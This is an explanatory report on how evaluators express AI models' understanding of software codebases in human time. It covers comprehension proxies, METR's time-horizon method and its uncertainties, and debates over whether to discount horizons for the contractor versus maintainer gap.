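# Measuring AI Understanding of Software Codebases in Human-Equivalent Time

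## What it means to understand a codebase, and to express that in human time

A codebase, or repository, is all the source files, tests and configuration that make up a software project, usually together with the history of changes to them. Much professional programming consists of changing an existing codebase, and a developer has to understand the code to change it safely. In recent years developers have handed a growing part of this work to AI models, and evaluators often express what the models can do in human time, for example as the ability to do tasks that would take a person an hour or a day. This unit is easy to grasp, but it is harder to tell how far such a figure measures a model's understanding of the code rather than its ability to finish a task. The answer depends on what the evaluators timed and whom they timed.

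### Codebases, models and agents

Codebases can be very large. For *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues monitored developers on seven commercial projects of 300,000 to 10 million lines. OpenCV, a widely used open-source image-processing library, has 1.2 million lines according to *Code Comprehensor* (2026), a paper on generating documentation for large repositories.

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words and symbols, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. In a blog post about coding models, Salesforce mentions windows of 128,000 and 1 million tokens. The larger window would hold half a million tokens, so Salesforce overstates the limit when it calls it impossible to read everything up front in a codebase of more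 than 500,000. But OpenCV would fit in neither window, since it comes to about 12 million tokens on the rough assumption that a line of code averages ten.

For this reason models usually work on codebases as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool (such as a file search, an editor or a test runner), receives the result as text, and chooses the next call. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold, or harness. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The benchmark *SWE-Time* (2026) covers 13 models in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and two in OpenAI's Codex, and it ranks models only against others in the same scaffold. In this benchmark, "time" means a repository's history, not human hours.

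### What a developer who understands a codebase can do

A developer who understands an online shop's codebase can find the file that computes sales tax, explain why a refunded order keeps its invoice number, and predict which reports will break if someone changes the date format. She may also know why the team chose that format.

These abilities fit the definition that Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, drew from fifty years of research. Comprehension is both the deliberate act of working out what source code means and the degree to which a person succeeds. That meaning includes at least what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. The author's intent is the hardest to recover from the files alone. The essay *Why Software Automation Is Hard* argues that experienced developers could not write down all they know about a system, because much of it comes to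 mind only when a task calls for it. Some of this knowledge does leave traces in a project's history of changes, and *Learning to Commit* (2026) describes an agent that learns the project's conventions from that history. The paper holds that this kind of onboarding separates a seasoned contributor from an outsourced newcomer.

How much understanding a developer needs depends on the job. Wyrich recounts an experiment by Littman and colleagues in which some programmers systematically traced how data moved through a program, while others read only the parts that seemed relevant to the change they were assigned. The systematic readers were better at making the change. But later work found that selective reading is common, and it is often necessary given the codebase sizes above.

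People can finish a task in code they only partly understand, so a finished task is weak evidence of comprehension. AI assistance seems to weaken it further. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, decoupled people's performance on tasks in existing code from their understanding of that code. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) raises the same concern about agents, which may produce a correct patch and still fail to explain why a function behaves as it does, or to find the right file among 500.

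### How researchers measure comprehension in people

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they give people a task that requires it and use some measure of how they do the task as a proxy. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on reading code with AI help, participants studied a piece of code and then had between two and three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions on maintenance, summary, structure and mental execution (running the code in one's head). Other researchers collect ratings of difficulty, track eye movements or scan readers' brains. Wyrich notes that few studies have compared these proxies and that most of those found no correlation between common ones, so two experiments on "comprehension" may well have measured different things.

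*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests which proxies for code comprehension are reliable by comparing them with the judgement of experienced engineers. Five professionals ranked eight Java methods from easiest to hardest to understand. The methods, which are self-contained blocks of code, were each 18 to 22 lines long and came from popular open-source projects.

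The ranking followed the Delphi technique, which brings experts towards agreement while keeping them anonymous to one another. In the first round, each expert worked alone, writing down what each of the eight methods did and what made it easy or hard before ranking them. In the second round, the experts saw where the others disagreed and why, and could revise their rankings. The third round was a moderated discussion on a web forum. The experts disagreed about the order of 13 of the 28 pairs of methods after the first round, and of four after the last. Their final rankings were then averaged.

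Next, 44 computer science undergraduates worked through the same methods. For each method, they described what the code did, worked out what it would return for a given input, answered a question about syntax (such as whether a certain constant appears in a condition), and rated the difficulty. Arvan and colleagues timed and marked the answers to get 14 proxies, then used Kendall's tau to compare each proxy's ranking of the methods with the experts' ranking. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

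| Proxy, measured on students | Agreement with the experts' ranking (tau) |
|---|---|
| Time to work out the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| The same, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the code does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the code was | 0.50 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
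| Correctness on the syntax question | −0.37 |

A tau of 0.86 means that ranking the methods by the students' times matched the experts' ranking on 26 of the 28 pairs. Time was also a better proxy than correctness on the same tasks, presumably because two readers can both reach the right answer even when one had to struggle for it. Only the five best proxies reached statistical significance, which is unsurprising given that there were just eight methods.

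This is encouraging for expressing understanding in human time, but it does not extend to whole codebases. The experts ranked how hard the code was, not how deeply each reader understood it. The study also used code methods that require no knowledge of the surrounding project, so it leaves out most of what makes a codebase difficult. The students sped up over the session without losing accuracy, so their times partly reflect practice with the test.

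Predicting how many minutes code takes to understand is also harder than predicting which code is easier to understand. In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) trained models to predict human measurements of comprehension from the code itself. Models that predicted a value for a single snippet often failed to beat naive guessing. Models that predicted which of two snippets people would on the whole find easier beat it in 96.8% of the configurations tested. The researchers attribute the difficulty of predicting single values partly to differences in readers' background and experience. A claim that some code takes forty minutes to understand therefore means little unless it is based on several readers and includes a description of who they were.

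### How much working time goes on comprehension

Arvan and colleagues state that developers spend 58% to 70% of their time on comprehension, a range taken from two earlier studies. The lower figure comes from Xia and colleagues, who logged the keyboard, mouse and application use of 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies for 3,148 working hours. Comprehension took 57.6% of the time, navigation 24.0%, editing 5.0% and other activities the rest. In one session, a developer looking for a bug spent 30 minutes understanding a single class (a unit of code that groups related methods) of over 2,000 lines.

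The 70% figure comes from a study of 18 developers by Minelli and colleagues, and it is the less reliable of the two. Xia and colleagues point out that only seven of the 18 were professionals and that three doctoral students supplied more than 85% of the data. Ko and colleagues found a lower figure, about 35%, in a controlled experiment with ten people, and *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) found a median of 50% over 34 changes, with wide variation between changes. All of these figures predate AI coding assistants.

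The 58% figure is not a reliable estimate of comprehension's share of any single task's length, because that share varies too much between changes. It also depends on the person, since senior developers in Xia's data spent a significantly smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones.

### Three meanings of human-equivalent time

Human-equivalent time is how long a specified kind of person needs to do work that a model does at a specified level of success. In practice, the phrase can refer to three different quantities.

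The most common measure is the time a person takes to complete a whole task in a codebase, including reading, editing and testing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses these timings to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, at which the model has a set chance of success, usually 50%. The people it times are what this literature calls low-context, meaning skilled but new to the code. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker compares them to a good engineer in the first day or week of a job, as opposed to a high-context maintainer, who knows the project and decides which changes it accepts. The total always includes some time spent understanding the code. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports, from a small survey, that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves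 of relevant information, even on tasks designed to need little context.

Familiarisation time is how long a newcomer spends learning a codebase before working on it at normal speed. The evidence here is thin and mostly self-reported. In interviews for *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of ways to guide novices through unfamiliar code, 14 participants said they would need hours to comprehend a new codebase and eight said days, depending largely on its size. Some were aiming only for an overview, others for enough understanding to make changes. Familiarisation can take longer on real projects. One newcomer in Xia's study logged 96 hours in two weeks while getting to know the project, though the researchers dropped the record as an outlier.

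Employers tend to track a milestone instead. According to Engineering Enablement's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026), a vendor's newsletter article based on a sample of 400 companies, developers who used AI daily took an average of 33 days from their start date to their tenth merged pull request (a proposed change that the project has accepted), down from 39 days in late 2025. An earlier comparison in some companies found 91 days without AI and 49 with daily use. As the article acknowledges, the milestone does not show how deeply new hires understand the systems they are changing. It also includes time spent waiting for accounts, assignments and reviews. Still, AI does seem to shorten the time developers need to start work on a new codebase. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, reported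 starting within 30 minutes where it used to take several days. Familiarisation time is thus changing, and a figure for it means little unless the reader knows whether the newcomer had an AI assistant.

Matching time is the time a person must spend with a codebase to score as well as the model on the same comprehension test. It comes closest to measuring comprehension itself, and an evaluator could find it by testing people after different amounts of study.

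All of these differ from the time the model itself takes. In trials for *AgentTime* (2026), agents re-implemented programs, work that could take people hours or days. GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 17.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 85 minutes.

The three can differ widely. Suppose the online shop has a bug that puts orders placed late on the last day of the month on the next month's invoice. The maintainer remembers that the billing code converts dates to another time zone, so she fixes the bug in 30 minutes. A contractor who has never seen the code needs five hours, four of them spent tracing how dates pass through the system. An agent also fixes the bug. An evaluator who measures the whole task would credit the agent with either 30 minutes or five hours of work, depending on which person the evaluator timed.

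Suppose also that the contractor would need three weeks on the project before fixing such bugs at the maintainer's pace. Those three weeks are the familiarisation time. Repairing one bug without this time does not show that the model has saved three weeks of onboarding, because nobody has checked whether it could do what the contractor could do after those weeks.

Finally, the evaluator writes twenty questions about how the shop's code works. The model answers 12 correctly. Contractors average 12 after two days of study, so the matching time for newcomers is two days. The maintainer gets 18 right without preparing, so there is no matching time for her. The model could have scored 12 even if it had failed to fix the bug.

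Eight searches, five on a preprint server and three on the open web, found no published evaluation that measures codebase comprehension itself in human time. Existing tests of comprehension report scores. *RepoProbe* (2026) checks a model's explanations against lists of required points and gives percentages, and *Code-QA-Bench* has another model grade each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these projects use people to check the answers or the grading, not to set a human time. For *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), human annotators explored 26 repositories and wrote their own answers, which were used to correct the reference answers. For *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), three software engineers rated 800 answers to check whether an automatic grader could be trusted. The searches did not cover news reports, the system cards that AI companies publish with their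 models, or the full text of every benchmark, so such a measurement may exist in an appendix.

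## METR's time horizon: from success rates to human hours

No test measures comprehension itself in hours, so the most widely quoted figure is METR's time horizon, which is based on completing whole tasks. METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and has since applied it to newer models with a larger set of tasks.

### The tasks and the people who time them

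The tasks come from three collections. Most are from HCAST, whose problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench adds machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. SWAA consists of single steps that take at most 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure early models, which fail at almost everything longer. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228.

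One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from example files how one data format maps to another, then write a script to do the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does, which requires some understanding of someone else's code.

Each HCAST task comes with written instructions, any code, data or documentation it needs, and a program that scores the result. Baseliners, the people METR pays to do the tasks, work in the same computing environment as the agents. They average about five years of relevant experience. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for finishing and for beating other baseliners' times.

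The other two collections, RE-Bench and SWAA, work differently. On RE-Bench, people have eight hours to get the best score they can, and a model passes if it reaches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff timed the SWAA steps, using a web application that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer.

When several baseliners complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the product, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does, because human times spread roughly symmetrically on a logarithmic scale.

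If nobody completes a task, METR's researchers estimate its length. They did this for 21 tasks in the 2025 paper and for 26 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, so the "human time" for the longest tasks is mostly a researcher's judgement. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task rated at 12 hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from three to 48 hours.

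### From success rates to a horizon

An agent typically attempts each task eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rates plotted against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. The curve has this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

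Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. METR fits h and β separately for each model. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the suite, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

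horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.6. This illustrative slope corresponds to a β of about 0.87. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The model reaches that level 2.31 doublings below four hours (1.39 divided by 0.6), so its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

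| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

One could therefore describe the same model as having a four-hour horizon or a 48-minute one. In the 2025 paper, real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, a gap of about tenfold.

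A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the results, describes how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon on the original suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length evidently leaves much of a task's difficulty unexplained. Some of that difficulty may come from how much unfamiliar code the task involves, which the formula doesn't include.

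### Leaving out the failed attempts

METR bases its task lengths only on successful attempts. In the 2025 paper, baseliners made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. If one professional finishes a task in three hours, METR rates it as a three-hour task, even if the two others who tried it gave up after six.

METR acknowledges this bias and gives two reasons for accepting it. Measuring how the chance of success grows with time spent would take many more attempts per task than it could afford. It also thinks many of the human failures had causes that do not apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also rewarded people for giving up early and moving to a task where they expected to earn more.

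METR says this makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half the human attempts succeeded. For tasks in existing code, the ratings may also leave out some of the extra time that people unfamiliar with the code would need, if those who finished were disproportionately people who already knew the libraries involved. METR does not test whether this happened.

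One way to account for the failures is to compute a time horizon for the baseliners themselves. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should be around eight hours, but it is about 1.5 hours. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and rejects its implication that OpenAI's o3 overtook METR's professionals in April 2025.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also accounts for human failures by finding the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human curve. This crossing point depends heavily on how well the people did. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, it would be 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's human data are too weak to show how models compare with people on long tasks.

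Errors in the task lengths can also have the opposite effect and inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely than others to have been overestimated. METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. It is therefore unclear whether the published horizons are too low or too high overall.

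### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR published these 50% horizons in January 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
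| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR gets the intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. Because all the models face the same tasks, an unusually easy or hard set would move all their horizons in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single value. The choice of tasks still matters a great deal. Moving to the new suite was the main reason GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the later GPT-4's fell by 57%.

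In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through that model's results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the horizons in the last rows of the table are probably somewhat high.

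After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR showed that this estimate was fragile. When METR recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, because without the occasional failures on easy tasks the fitted curve was steeper. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few RE-Bench problems on which the model had done very well.

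In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at "likely at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, so there was little data on where the model's success rate began to fall. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, in a range that the tasks covered better.

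The problem began before the 16-hour mark. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another LessWrong essay, criticised the wide intervals and the shortage of long tasks. A reply from METR's side defended the comparisons between models but conceded that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was already too long for the suite to measure accurately.

The growth rate is better established than the latest values. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the newer suite, METR measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. On the older tasks, the doubling times for the same periods were 165 and 109 days. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's series and dates it to October 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up,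 but the size of the change is less certain. People timed so few of the long tasks that most of the lengths are estimates, and a systematic error in those estimates would make progress look faster or slower than it was.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports METR's results: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week,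 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but the doubling time of about 110 days fits METR's earlier measurements.

The models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The working-week figure therefore applies to tasks that a program can check, and many questions about a codebase, such as whether a design still suits its purpose, cannot be checked that way.

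### Self-contained tasks and newcomers' hours

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so a person or agent needs to know little beyond what comes with the task. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. In its example, a maintainer fixing a bug guesses at the cause from earlier bugs she remembers, finds the relevant code quickly because she knows the codebase, and chooses between a quick patch and a thorough repair based on what her organisation cares about. This is a good description of understanding a codebase, but METR builds its tasks to need as little of this context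 as possible.

The horizon still reflects some comprehension, limited to what someone new to the supplied code can work out during the task. To speed up the trading tool, for example, a model must learn what the tool does. But the result is a single pass or fail that also depends on planning, writing code and recovering from errors, so a longer horizon could come from improvement in any of these skills.

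METR's review of failed runs suggests that agents sometimes failed because they hadn't read enough. METR classed 16 of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, and eight of 31 by GPT-4, as abandoning the task too early. This often meant the agent submitted an answer before looking at all the code or information it needed. In one task, agents typically guessed how to call a programming interface and opened the supplied documentation only after an error. Both models are now old, and o1's failures came on harder tasks than GPT-4's, so these counts are weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way.

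METR's time ratings are longer because it times newcomers rather than insiders. It acknowledges that the ratings probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their normal job. In its own small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a 12-hour horizon cannot be read as 12 hours of a maintainer's work.

The time horizon also can't be read as familiarisation time saved, although the 2025 paper suggests a link between the horizon and onboarding. The paper argues that new hires begin to complete their onboarding after about a month, so a model with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) could perhaps acquire context as an employee does. That would follow if the month-long tasks included learning an unfamiliar project. If the tasks were self-contained, a model might write a month's worth of new software from a complete specification and still do badly in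 a ten-year-old codebase with many unwritten rules.

### Reading that can be split

METR defines a long task as a coherent piece of work that people cannot trivially divide into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. It treats the search for a needle in a haystack of ten million words the same way. Under this definition, a model that reads a large codebase in minutes does not get credit for months of human work just because a person would take that long to read it.

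OpenCV has 1.2 million lines. At an assumed 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, to read it. But 100 people could list every place that calls a certain function in 12 hours by reading 12,000 lines each, without needing to know what the others found. A model that produces this list saves a great deal of labour, but it has not shown a 1,200-hour horizon. A model whose context window can hold the whole codebase has not shown one either, because the amount of text it takes in does not determine how long the task is.

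Other questions about a codebase are much harder to divide. Suppose a developer wants to know why a refunded order in an online shop keeps its invoice number. She finds that the refund code calls the accounting code, that the accounting code depends on a setting, and that someone added the setting to satisfy a tax rule. She needs each discovery to know where to look next, so 99 colleagues reading other files would hardly speed her up. METR gives a similar example of a long task, debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

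Most work in a codebase involves searching widely for the relevant files, which several developers could do in parallel, and then fitting the findings into one explanation. Only the second part adds much to the length of a task in METR's sense.

Matching time, by contrast, counts every hour of reading, because it concerns one person studying for a comprehension test who cannot divide the reading among others. On a test of scattered facts about OpenCV, a model could have a matching time of many weeks, even though METR would regard the same test as a short task repeated many times. Weeks of matching time would be evidence of a long horizon only if the questions required long chains of findings, each depending on the one before.

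## The same issues timed twice: outside contractors and repository maintainers

METR's time ratings come from people who are new to the code. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR also ran a small check of how long the same work takes people who know the code. It chose five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of its own repositories, which holds software for analysing evaluation results. METR recorded how long its staff took to resolve them during their normal work, then had outside contractors from its pool of baseliners try the same issues.

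Maintainers graded the solutions as if they were reviewing pull requests. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as is, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so METR split it in two, and the table has six rows. The last two columns are calculated from the times.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Difference |
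|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9, first part | 235 min | no time given | – | – | – |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| 10 | 20 min | no time given | – | – | – |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 88 min |

METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This range has been quoted widely, but it comes from only four pairs of times, and in three of them the maintainer's time is five minutes. If the maintainer had spent eight minutes on issue 1 instead of five, the ratio would have been 10 instead of 16. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor on issue 8 stopped with a solution that still needed changes. On the second part of issue 9, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

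Two of the issues show where the time went. In issue 1, a program crashed because the folder where it tried to save a chart did not exist. Someone who knows which file controls that step can add the missing folder in minutes. Issue 8 was a one-sentence note that the code for resampling results did not reweight the runs. A newcomer has to work out what the runs are, how the resampling works and which weights the note refers to before changing anything.

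Some contractors did not know the tools and techniques the codebase used, so not all of their extra time went on learning the codebase itself. For example, they asked what DVC was (a tool that manages data and the steps of an analysis) or needed a reminder of what bootstrapping meant (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). A contractor who already knew both would presumably have been faster without knowing any more about METR's code. METR's staff may also be quicker programmers.

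Contractors were closer to maintainers in speed when they only had to judge a finished change. When METR had contractors mark solutions, they averaged eight minutes on each, compared with 3.5 for maintainers, a ratio of about 2.3. But the contractors' marks were much less consistent, with correlations of 50% to 60%, against 88% to 91% for maintainers.

### Whose times the models' results fitted

METR ran three models on the issues, usually five or more times each. The table shows each model's average score on the four issues that have both human times, along with the model's 50% horizon, which METR had measured on its main tasks.

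| Model | 50% horizon | Issue 1 | Issue 8 | Issue 9, second part | Issue 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 min | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| o1 | 39 min | 0.88 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o had average success rates of 0.36, 0.43 and 0.09 respectively. The maintainers' times predict success rates above one half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on all four issues, and for GPT-4o on the three that took maintainers five minutes. The contractors' times predict rates below one half, because they were all longer than an hour, well beyond any of the three models' time horizons. METR therefore suggests that time horizons correspond better to low-context than to high-context human labour.

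The contractors' times match the models' results only loosely, though. o1 nearly always solved two of the issues and never solved the other two, although the contractors took similar amounts of time on all four. The models also struggled with different things than the contractors did. METR found that the models knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The match could therefore be partly a coincidence, and it might not hold in a codebase that uses only tools the contractors know.

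Issue 11 shows how misleading a maintainer's time can be. It required simple comments in ten Python files, which took the maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. No model fully succeeded in about 30 attempts.

### Dividing the horizon by the ratio

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued that readers should divide METR's time horizons by this ratio. At the time, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. It would be only 3 to 10 minutes if the tasks were timed on insiders who already know the code.

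Such a discount pushes back any date forecast from the trend. If the true horizon is smaller by a factor of k, it reaches the same target log2(k) doubling times later. The table uses METR's original long-run doubling time of seven months and a faster one of four months, which is closer to METR's later measurements.

| Discount k | Extra doublings | Delay if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 4 months |
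|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 29 months | 17 months |
| 50 | 5.6 | 40 months | 23 months |

Newman's estimate corresponds to the last row. He took 10 as a middle value for the context discount and multiplied it by 5 to require an 80% success rate instead of 50%. At a seven-month doubling time, the combined factor of 50 delays the arrival of models that can do month-long software tasks by more than three years.

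Even a large discount matters less than a change in the growth rate. In an example from METR's paper, going from o1's 39-minute horizon to one month of work takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the doubling time METR assumes. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate adds 4.8.

Newman's discount has a more basic problem, because its ratio comes from a different kind of task. The self-contained tasks behind METR's time horizons need little context, so already knowing the code should save much less time on them than it did on the five internal issues. METR adds that its baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes its tasks look shorter. An insider therefore probably would not complete METR's standard tasks 5 to 18 times faster than the baseliners.

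The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects to this defence because most software development depends on context. Anyone who wants to know when AI will automate it should therefore compare models with people who have that context, on tasks that require it. Removing the context makes the comparison fairer but less relevant. This seems right as a criticism of what the horizon can predict about jobs, but it doesn't give a number to divide the horizon by.

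### Learning time as a cost paid once

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Newman that the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. The contractors had to learn something about the codebase before they could make a five-minute change, and that learning took most of their time. On a month-long task, it would take a much smaller share.

A simple model makes the argument precise. Let W be the hours that a task takes someone who already knows the codebase, and let A be the hours that a newcomer must spend learning first. The newcomer needs W + A hours in total, so the ratio between the two is:

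(W + A) / W = 1 + A/W

If the work takes one hour and learning the codebase takes nine, a newcomer takes ten times as long as a maintainer. If each takes 160 hours, about a month, the newcomer takes only twice as long, even though they have nearly 18 times as much to learn.

METR's four pairs are roughly what one would see if every contractor needed a fixed period of about 80 minutes to get started. The ratios of contractor to maintainer time range from 5.7 to 19, but the differences all lie between 64 and 93 minutes and average 80. With so few pairs, this may be chance, particularly as three of the maintainers' times are the same.

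The longest issue, the first part of issue 9, would have been a much better test of whether newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of the maintainer's time, but METR gives no contractor's time for it. A maintainer took 235 minutes. If newcomers take a fixed 80 minutes longer, a contractor would need about five and a quarter hours, only 1.3 times as long. If they are always 5 to 18 times slower, a contractor would need 20 to 70 hours.

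The time needed to learn a codebase is unlikely to stay at 80 minutes on longer tasks, because larger changes usually involve more of the code. Greenblatt guessed that a month-long task needing a lot of context would take a newcomer two months, or perhaps six in an especially difficult field. For a task such as adding an optimisation to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, he thought already having the context would make a person two to four times faster at most. He suggested delaying the forecast by about one doubling, or seven months.

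A forecast should use the ratio at the target task length rather than the ratio on the short tasks that METR timed. Greenblatt's argument is stronger here, and Newman agreed that the gap should narrow as tasks get longer. But the size of the delay still depends on guesses. If newcomers needed six months for a one-month task, the ratio would be six, which is within METR's range, and the delay would be 18 months at the slower doubling time.

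Newman also pointed out that a shrinking ratio affects the measured growth rate. Suppose a newcomer always needs 80 minutes of learning that an insider doesn't. A task that takes a newcomer 90 minutes then takes an insider 10, and one that takes a newcomer 180 takes an insider 100. If a model's horizon doubles from 90 to 180 minutes in newcomers' time, it grows tenfold in insiders' time. Measured in insiders' time, models would therefore start much lower but improve faster, until learning became a small part of the newcomer's total.

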